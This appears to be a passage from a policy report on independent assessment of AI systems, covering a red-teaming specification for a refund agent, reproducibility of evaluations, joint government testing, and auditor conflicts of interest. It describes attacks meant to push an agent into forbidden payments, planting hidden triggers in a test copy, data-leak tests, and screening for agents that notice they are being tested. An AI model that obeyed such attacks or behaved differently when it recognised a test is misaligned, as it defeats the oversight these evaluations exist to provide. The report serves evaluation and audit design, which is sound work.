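| **Population and sample** | 500 scenarios drawn at random from a secret list of 4,000, in fixed shares across six languages and five kinds of attack. No two use the same template. |
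| **Elicitation** | Ten tries per scenario, each a new conversation of up to 20 customer messages. A named attack model with a fixed computing budget and no memory of earlier tries. Tuning uses 100 other scenarios. The same attacks must succeed in at least 80% of scenarios against a deliberately weakened copy. |
| **Grader** | Code compares payments with the policy. Two people check every reported success and 600 random failures, without seeing each other's decisions. The report gives both error rates. |
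| **Refusals, crashes and timeouts** | A refusal counts as a failed attack. Any forbidden payment counts as a success, even if the agent then crashes. The assessor reruns other crashes and timeouts once, then reports the rate with the unresolved tries counted first as failures and then as successes. |
| **Aggregation** | Main result: successful tries divided by all 5,000 tries. Second result: share of scenarios with at least one success in 10. The assessor publishes the number of successes for every scenario, without its text. |
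| **Uncertainty** | 95% intervals for new scenarios of the same kinds, calculated by resampling whole scenarios rather than single tries. |
| **Pass threshold** | The upper end of the interval must be below 1% for the main result and below 5% for the second. |
| **Test recognition** | The assessor searches replies and available reasoning for mentions of a test, and reports success rates with and without those tries. |
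| **Date and validity** | Tests ran from 1 to 4 December 2026. The result expires on 4 March 2027. It is void earlier if the company changes the model, host, instructions, tools, filter or approval rule, if scenarios leak, if someone finds a grading fault that could change the verdict, or if the agent mentions a test in more than 5% of tries. |

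## How closely separate assessors agree

Two firms that both followed the refund agent's specification would still report slightly different numbers, because the agent's behavior varies from one conversation to the next and each firm would build its own copy of the payment system. Testing laboratories have long measured this kind of disagreement, so for many of their methods they know how large a gap between two results must be to indicate more than ordinary variation, but AI assessors mostly don't know this yet.

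### Repeatability and reproducibility

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same assessor repeats the same test under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different assessors apply the same measure definition to the same system. Laboratories calculate both with ISO 5725, a standard whose first part is ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*. Its basic model treats each result as a sum:

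*result = general average + assessor's bias + random error*

An assessor with a positive bias tends to score every system higher than other assessors do. Bias and random error are independent, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

*reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + variance between assessors*

Suppose several assessors score the same AI system out of 100. When one assessor repeats the test, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the assessors' biases have a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between two scores from one assessor then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and 95% of such gaps are smaller than 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 points. A score from an assessor chosen at random varies with both repeat error and bias, so its standard deviation is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. The gap between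 scores from two such assessors has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and 95% of these gaps are smaller than about 8.8 points.

If a developer's old model scored 80 and its new model scores 85, the improvement is probably real if one assessor tested both. With different assessors, a 5-point gap could easily appear without any improvement. Repeating the tests barely helps, because it doesn't reduce the assessors' bias. Even if each assessor averaged 100 runs, the limit for two assessors would fall only from 8.8 to 8.3 points.

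To estimate these figures, an organiser asks each assessor to test the same system several times. ISO's basic method requires the same number of results from every laboratory. An average of *n* runs contains only 1/*n* of the repeatability variance, so the formula in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, adds the rest back:

*reproducibility variance = variance of the assessors' averages + (1 − 1/n) × repeatability variance*

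With four runs each, the averages in the example would have a variance of 9.25. Adding three quarters of 1 gives 10, which equals 1² + 3².

Reliably estimating how much assessors' biases vary takes many assessors. If there are only three and their biases appear to have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 19. With 15 assessors, the range narrows to between 2.2 and 4.7. ISO's method applies to procedures that are already standard and in regular use at several laboratories, and few AI tests meet those conditions.

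Some AI tests give quite different scores when the same set-up is run again. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one unchanged set-up on LiveMCPBench, here a set of 95 tasks for agents that use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a difference between two single runs means little unless it is at least about 15 points. Chance in the agent's behaviour could explain most of this variation, since independent successes and failures on 95 tasks can produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points. But the AI judge also writes new grading criteria for each run, so it may judge the same task by different standards in different runs. An assessor could fix the criteria in advance and report the average of five runs, which would reduce the difference needed from about 15 points to 7 or less.

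### Proficiency testing

In a *proficiency test*, an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their results with an agreed value. ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for accredited laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

Suppose an organiser sends 20 laboratories portions of the same water. It has already checked that the portions are alike and won't change in the post. The agreed value for lead is 10 micrograms per litre, and the organiser considers a standard deviation of 0.5 acceptable. Each laboratory gets a score:

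*z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ acceptable standard deviation*

A laboratory that reports 11.8 has a *z* of 3.6. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores above 3 or below −3 should find out what went wrong. The agreed value can come from an expert laboratory, from the participants' own results, or from a known amount of lead that the organiser added.

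An AI version would need a frozen reference system, shared tasks and blind submission. Freezing the system is easier than keeping water stable in one respect, since every copy of a model's weights is identical. But in tests by the research group Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the choice of hosting company caused the widest swings in scores. One test ran the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 hosts. The organiser should therefore run the reference system itself, with fixed instructions, tools and settings, and give every assessor the same access. A developer of a closed model would have to keep an old version available for the test.

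The organiser could run two rounds. In the first, all assessors use the same tasks, so any disagreement beyond chance comes from how they run and grade them. In the second, each assessor writes its own tasks from the measure definition. If the results are much further apart in the second round, the definition doesn't specify the tasks precisely enough. In both rounds, assessors should submit their results before seeing anyone else's, because an assessor that knows the others found 2% will check its own result much harder for mistakes if it got 9% than if it also got 2%.

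Setting the agreed value is the hardest part. If the organiser averages the participants' results and most of them use weak attacks, the one skilled assessor will get the worst score. It is better to plant weaknesses, much as one would add a known amount of lead to a sample. The organiser could train a copy of the refund agent to pay whenever a customer quotes a certain invoice format, plant nine similar weaknesses, and count how many of the ten each assessor finds. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than unintended ones, so the count is only a rough guide to an assessor's skill on real systems.

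### What governments found when they tested together

The best direct evidence comes from the International Network's government AI institutes, which have tested models jointly since 2024. In the first exercise, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Their experts met every week to coordinate. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, published these scores from two of the tests:

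| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before Singapore's correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after it | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. They still got different scores, and they found the causes only after sharing code and reading the transcripts together. Their software differed in how it extracted the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. In a proficiency test with an agreed value of 96 and an acceptable standard deviation of 1 point, Singapore's first score would have had a *z* of about −6. Competing commercial assessors would probably be less willing to share their code,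 so a similar mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0 to see how much the prompt mattered. The UK gave the model basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore gave it basic instructions with four. The US gave it detailed instructions, asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt. The UK reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the US one of 0.3, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. Each margin covered only chance variation within one institute's method.

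The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents and involved nine participants. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests in nine languages and institutes from other countries helped grade the results. This part is therefore better evidence of disagreement between graders than between complete assessments. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%.

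The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. For example, when an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, but some judges passed it. The errors therefore didn't cancel out. If a judge disagrees with human graders on 25% of tasks and is more lenient in four out of five of those cases, its pass rate will be 15 percentage points higher than theirs. For Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders, so no single correction would work for every language.

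Human graders also disagreed with each other. One might see harm in a transcript where another saw none, and some marked unclear cases as "not applicable" more readily than others. Some tasks were ambiguous. For example, it isn't obvious whether an agent has done anything wrong if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

### Two institutes, three agents

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to having several auditors assess one system. The Singapore and Korea institutes together wrote 12 office tasks that involve sensitive data, such as welcoming a new employee without passing on a colleague's passwords. Each institute then built its own test software and ran the same three agents 10 times on every task. The paper reports how often each agent did everything correctly and safely. Singapore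 left out 17 unfinished runs that hit its limit, while Korea had none to leave out, so the last column recalculates Singapore's figures with those runs counted as failures.

| Tasks designed by | Agent | Korea's result | Singapore's result | Singapore's, with unfinished runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 15.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Singapore | B | 35.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Singapore | C | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
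| Korea | A | 20.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 31.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Korea | C | 18.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% |

Five of the six pairs agree closely. With about 60 runs on each side, chance often produces gaps of 7 points, so agreement this close is partly luck. The sixth pair differs by 23 points, a gap that chance would produce in only about one comparison in a hundred. The two institutes disagreed on how often Agent B completed those tasks correctly, but they nearly agreed on its safety. Singapore rated every run fully safe, and Korea rated 59 of 60 fully safe.

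The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways. Singapore's agents talked directly to a simulated user, while Korea's had to call the user as a tool. Singapore stopped agents after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Singapore used imitation or local tools, and Korea used some live ones.

The institutes also disagreed about which agent was best. On Korea's tasks, Singapore found that Agent B met the most requirements for correct work (93.5%, against 86.4% for Agent A), while Korea put Agent A first (90.2%, against 84.5% for Agent B). This is a problem for the simple model in ISO 5725, which assumes that an assessor who scores one system too high will score every system too high. If the bias depends on the system, even one assessor's scores for two systems may not be comparable.

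Both institutes also left safety requirements out of the safety score when the agent had no opportunity to break them, marking them "not applicable". For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it. For Agent C on Korea's tasks, Singapore excluded 2.5% of safety requirements and Korea excluded 19.1%. The safety scores were similar, at 84.6% in Singapore and 80.2% in Korea, but Korea's score covered a good deal less of the agent's behaviour.

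Grading went much better than in 2025. The AI judge agreed with people on 99.3% of the requirements they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues had replaced general questions with narrow factual ones, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). The tasks and models had also changed, so the new questions may not explain all of the improvement.

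The institutes used the same requirements and the same judge, and they had designed the tasks together. Separate firms would have less in common and would probably disagree more.

### When different groups run the same benchmark

Developers and outsiders can agree closely on simple tests with known answers. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on eight leading models and compared its scores with published ones, nearly all from the developers. The gaps ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence against large exaggeration in the published scores. But the published score was higher for six of the eight models, and Epoch could have missed a smaller exaggeration because its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points.

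Across AI testing more broadly, organisations rarely check each other's results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Readers usually can't find out why, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

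The software around a model, often called a *harness* or *scaffold*, explains some of the larger gaps. It gives the model tools and controls what the model sees and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. Both scores are valid, since a buyer might use either harness. They mislead only when someone compares one with a rival model's score from a different harness.

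Assessors can check their copy of a test before using it on a new model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes *parity experiments*, in which engineers run the original benchmark and their adapted version with the same agent, model, tools, prompts and settings. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, either the adaptation or the original has a fault. The engineers often found that a benchmark's own reference solutions failed its tests. A parity experiment costs much less than a proficiency test, and it would probably have caught a fault like the one in Singapore's GSM8K software.

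### What ESG ratings add

Financial researchers have studied disagreement between assessors on a much larger scale. ESG ratings, which investors use to choose shares, grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent rating agencies. An earlier version of the study covered five agencies and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. At that correlation, one agency's ratings account for only about 37% of the variation in another's (0.61²). Credit ratings from different agencies agree far more closely.

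The researchers mapped the agencies' methods onto a common set of categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Share of disagreement | ESG example | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | One firm counts successful tries, another counts scenarios with any success |
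| Scope | 38% | One agency includes lobbying, another does not | One firm includes leaks of account details, another does not |
| Weight | 6% | One agency gives pollution more weight than another does | One firm gives fraud more weight than privacy |

Even if all the ESG agencies had covered the same subjects, most of their disagreement would have remained, because they measured those subjects differently. Agreeing on a list of risks and a formula for combining them may therefore not be enough to make AI assessments comparable. The percentages don't carry over to AI, since they depend on the agencies and companies in the study.

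Berg and colleagues also found a *rater effect*, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores in particular categories. Something similar could happen if a grader knows which developer made a model or has just read ten excellent answers from it. Assessors of AI systems can easily reduce this risk by hiding the model's name and mixing transcripts from different systems.

AI assessors have a big advantage over ESG agencies, which depend heavily on company disclosures and can't rerun a company's year under different conditions. Two AI assessors can test identical copies of a system hundreds of times, changing one setting at a time until they find out why their results differ. For some measures, they can also check which result is correct, for example by confirming whether the refund agent made a payment. Governance audits offer fewer chances to repeat tests or check results,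 and the conflicting verdicts on online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act look more like the ESG case.

Correlation is also a poor measure of agreement for AI. Estimating it well requires dozens of rated systems, and there are few frontier models. It also ignores consistent bias. If one assessor always reports an attack rate twice as high as another's, their results correlate perfectly, but an agent that scores 0.8% with one and 1.6% with the other meets a 1% limit only in the first assessment. The reproducibility standard deviation includes this bias.

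### What a written definition can settle

A written definition works best on disagreements about scoring. *Rollout Cards* (2026) catalogues 37 discrepancies in how evaluators report agents' success, cost and speed. In five of them, people scored the same output under different rules and got different numbers. A rule for extracting answers or counting unfinished runs takes almost no effort to write down, and following it loses no useful information. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends that scoring should always be comparable, while prompts and settings may have to vary with the purpose of the test.

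The definition should come with working code, because prose leaves gaps. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rebuilt several cybersecurity benchmarks, which required comparing their documentation with what the published software did. Where these were incomplete or inconsistent, the researchers had to choose a setting themselves, and they warn that their choice may not be the only correct one.

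Some settings have little effect on results. In the cybersecurity part of the 2025 exercise, the UK's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. According to Seah and colleagues, changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. The agents often found another way to do the task, such as running Python from the command line. Doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process barely helped. But raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, clearly hurt one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. An assessor can't know in advance which kind of model it has, so a definition should fix the temperature.

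Assessors who use the same definitions can still make the same mistakes. The instructions for one puzzle in that exercise gave the file name as "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Any number of assessors could follow the same instructions and agree on a score that was too low. Only someone who reads the transcripts would notice, so a definition should require assessors to read a sample of failed attempts.

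Disagreements that come from elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, are the hardest to remove. If the institutes had all adopted the UK's simple prompt for SQuAD2.0, they would probably have agreed on about 73%, and nobody would have learned that the model could reach 83%. A definition can require a minimum budget and a test against a deliberately weakened system, but it can't ensure that an assessor will think of an attack nobody has tried before.

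When assessors get different results in tests for dangerous abilities, they shouldn't average them. If two teams report that a model can't break into a well-protected network, but a third gets it to do so and another team repeats the attack, then the model can do it and the first two teams just didn't find the attack. Differences between assessors' results in these tests partly reflect the assessors' skill, so readers should give more weight to the highest verified result than to the consensus.

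Agreement is weaker evidence still when assessors use similar tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. If all nine were equally correlated, a correlation of about 0.44 would be enough to produce this result. Earlier, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in software. They had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. If every accredited assessor graded with the same popular model, their results could agree to within a point even though they all missed the same kind of harmful answer.

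## Whether assessors paid by the companies they assess can be trusted

Assessors may all make the same mistake because they use the same tools, or because they all want the client to hire them again. A developer normally chooses its assessor, pays the fee and can pick someone else next year, so an unfavourable report can cost the assessor money. When X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, other auditors could conclude that leniency helps them keep clients, whatever X's reasons were.

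Working for free only partly solves this conflict of interest. METR doesn't charge developers for some of its assessments, but it still needs their permission to access unreleased models, and a developer could withdraw that access if an evaluator embarrassed it.

### How AI assessors can lose their independence

Desai argues that the accord should define independence, giving the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then judges them. The firm's assessors would have to criticise their own colleagues to report that a control doesn't work.

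An assessor that had no part in designing a system may still hope to sell its developer a large consulting contract. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients willing to buy other services from them later. Garages that test exhaust were also more likely to pass a car with high emissions if they had more to sell to its owner. But a study of independent experts who report on takeovers found no such effect on the quality of their reports.

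A client can also get a flattering report from an honest assessor by controlling the questions and the publicity. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, controlled the audit's scope and handled all public communication about the results. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the audit. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, helped its auditors decide what to ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit".

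AI evaluators may depend on the client for their tools. They often use a leading model to write attacks or grade answers, and the best one may belong to the company under assessment. That company could raise the price, limit the evaluator's use or change the model halfway through the work. The model might also give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. An evaluator can reduce these risks by also grading answers with a rival's model, but this costs more.

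Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Developers probably pay skilled testers more than evaluators do, and an evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to fix this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution by standard procedures and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

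Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

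Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
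- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants that had stayed in the old system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants within the limit, but the engineers found only 41%. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75–100% of it, compared with 19% in the engineers' re-checks. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without attracting attention.

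The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles when the true share was 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This is good evidence that incentives caused most of the false reports, and that the new system didn't simply attract better auditors.

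The plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network the four economists belong to, gives the fall as 28%. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group reduces the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants also risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10% of cases when it was less than 50% over.

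Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the assignments. Plants pay a fixed price for the audits.

### Whether the same system would work for AI

The experiment tested the four features together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from textile manufacturing in relevant ways.

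Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth, and some already work for its rivals, so a random draw would have few candidates. A small market also makes dishonesty harder to catch. Suppose an assessor falsifies every report and each report has a 20% chance of a re-check. The chance of at least one re-check is 89% if the assessor has 10 clients (1 − 0.8^10), but 36% if it has two (1 − 0.8^2). To catch dishonesty reliably, a regulator would have to re-check most frontier assessments. With only six companies in the accord, that might be affordable, though it would need more of the already scarce specialists.

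Confidentiality is a further obstacle, because a developer would have to show its secrets to people it didn't choose. The developer could vet a list of assessors for security, and someone else could then pick from the list. The developer would need to give reasons for each rejection. Otherwise, it could use security as an excuse to remove the toughest assessors. Assignments should probably last several years, since a new assessor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest something similar for financial auditors, who also need time to learn a client's books.

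Re-checks would work even better for the refund agent than for a plant's emissions, because a company can keep an exact copy of the agent, while emissions may change in the days between an audit and a re-check. Re-checks would work badly for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the second assessor may be less skilled. An assessor who found an attack that nobody else had thought of could then lose a bonus for matching the re-check. It would be better to pay a bonus for weaknesses that a second team can reproduce once it knows the method.

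Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. The accord is voluntary, so honest reports might not change what developers do.

### What financial auditing changed after Enron

US law has tried to control the same conflict of interest in financial auditing while still letting clients pay their auditors. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, bought both audits and consulting from Arthur Andersen. Raji and colleagues describe a widespread view that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing them, contributed to Enron overstating its profits by $1.5 billion.

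Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The rules that followed list ten kinds of service that auditors may not sell to companies whose accounts they audit. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, they include bookkeeping, designing financial systems, valuing assets, actuarial work and running the client's internal audit. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which contains the US securities regulator's version of the rules, has several other protections:

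- A committee of the client's board must approve in advance everything the auditor sells to the company.
- The partner who leads the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- An audit firm generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial role at the client within about a year. People who spent ten hours or less on the audit are usually exempt.
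- A partner can't earn a bonus for selling other services to an audit client.
- The client must tell investors how much it pays the auditor for audits and for other work.

The audit firm itself can keep the same client indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms' files and must publish its findings. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspection appears to help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors that the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it couldn't inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies.

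The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
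| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors mostly pick the ones that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. But readers can't tell when an audit opinion lacks enough evidence. The PCAOB put the deficiency rate at 39% in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

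It isn't clear how much of the improvement in 2025 is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer, puts the odds that the four largest firms improved by chance at 1 in 14,000. Kramer suspects that oversight softened after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but admits that this is speculative. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, whose rate fell furthest among the four, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

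Enforcement did slow down. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five after that. Anyone who sets up an inspector for AI assessors will face the same difficulty of protecting the inspector's own independence.

The German payments company Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). EY had given Wirecard clean audits for more than a decade. In 2023, the German regulator found that EY had breached its professional duty in three of those audits. It fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on major new audit clients for two years, though EY could keep its existing ones, according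 to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*.

The case shows that auditors can fail for years on one of the clearest questions in accounting, whether the money is in the bank. It doesn't prove that fees biased the auditors, because the regulator didn't decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence.

### Who chooses and pays in other industries

Raji and colleagues compared 13 US audit systems, 10 of which use third parties. The table groups those 10 by who chooses and pays the auditor, and also includes the accord.

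| Subject | Who chooses and pays | Auditors | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products, organic food, medical devices, telecommunications equipment | The company | Private | Accreditation |
| Company accounts, greenhouse gas emissions in California | The company | Private | Accreditation and rotation |
| Nursing homes, clinical trials, drugs already on sale, whistleblowers' reports about aviation | The regulator | Public | No financial dependence on the company |
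| Frontier AI under the accord | The developer | Private | None specified, though the assessor must be "independent" |

In every older system where the company chooses a private third-party auditor, someone else must first accredit or recognise the auditor. A toy maker, for example, must choose a safety tester that has been accredited or recognised. The accord has no such requirement, so a frontier developer has more freedom to choose its auditor.

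Public inspectors avoid the conflict of interest created by fees, but there are too few of them. Three of the four public systems use complaints or signs of risk to decide what to inspect. None of the 13 systems uses Gujarat's compromise, in which a regulator assigns private auditors. When Duflo and colleagues wrote up their experiment, the audited company hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of.

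### Remedies for AI assessments

Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. Developers could still choose and pay their assessors, including Desai's own firm, but the proposals would improve on the accord. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

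Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the signatories could start immediately. If readers know that an assessor earned $200,000 from an assessment and $5 million from consulting for the same developer, they can treat its conclusions with suspicion, but they can't tell how much bias to correct for. It was well known in Gujarat that plants paid their auditors, and the regulator responded by giving the audits little attention.

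Cooling-off periods would stop people from assessing recent colleagues or negotiating for a job with a client. But in such a small field, a long ban could discourage good people from becoming evaluators. Keeping the person off that client's assessment would usually be enough, without excluding their whole organisation.

The evidence for **rotating assessors** is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. In financial auditing, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner took over, but researchers found few other benefits. A new assessor also has to start learning again, so rotating the lead evaluator would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole organisation.

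Pooled fees would make an assessor less dependent on any one developer. The accord's signatories could set up a fund without waiting for a law, but if each chose its own assessor, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The fund's source of income could also encourage leniency. An article in Communications of the ACM proposes a non-profit auditor, SAFEAI, that would charge nothing for audits and license its logo to companies that pass, so it would lose potential income every time it failed a company.

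**Assignment by a regulator** has the best evidence, at least when combined with pooled fees and re-checks. It directly addresses the client's power to choose and replace the assessor, but it needs a regulator with legal authority, technical knowledge and some protection from political pressure. Raji and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could choose the assessors instead, which might suit a voluntary scheme better.

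Insurers that hire assessors have a reason to want accurate results, because they lose money if they insure a dangerous system too cheaply. This could work well for the refund agent, which fails often enough for insurers to price the risk. It would work less well for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether an attack causes $50 million or $50 billion in damage. Insurers also want to sell policies, and AIUC earns money from certificates as well.

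The most practical approach for the accord's signatories is probably a common fund and an outside body that assigns assessors from a list vetted for security. A second team should also repeat part of each assessment. This would cost more than hiring a familiar firm, but very little compared with what these companies spend on training models.

### What a precise measure can prevent

Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they had numerical limits and standard procedures. Because the measures were precise, an engineer could catch a false reading by measuring the same pollutant in the same place. Nobody could have checked an opinion that a plant was "environmentally responsible" this way.

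The refund agent's specification would similarly prevent an assessor from quietly leaving out the hardest test cases for the €200 approval rule or counting only the first try. A biased assessor could still stop looking for cleverer attacks once its first ones worked against the weakened copy. It could also describe a narrow pass as proof that the agent is "secure".

Rules about faulty tests can also let assessors favor the companies that pay them. Suppose an agent is so close to the limit that it has a 50% chance of passing. If the assessor looks for a grading fault only after a failure, finds one and repeats the test, that chance rises to 75%, without the assessor falsifying anything. To prevent this, assessors should check for faults before they see the result and publish every run, including those they reject.

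Small distortions are the hardest to prove. If two honest assessors' scores can easily differ by 8.8 points out of 100, as in the earlier example, a single re-check won't expose an assessor that adds 3 points for a paying client. Many re-checks could reveal that its scores are consistently high, but the cause might be a method that produces high scores for everyone. The Gujarat researchers distinguished between these explanations by comparing the same audit firms at plants that had chosen them and plants that hadn't. If developers chose some of their assessors and an outside body assigned the others, the same comparison would show whether an AI assessor gives higher scores to the clients that chose it.

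## Who should write the definitions, and how fixed they should be

If an outside body assigns assessors and a second team re-checks their work, both teams need the same written definition. Auditors in Gujarat could use pollution limits already set in law. For most AI measures, nobody has written an equivalent, and several kinds of organisation are competing to do it.

### The rival authors

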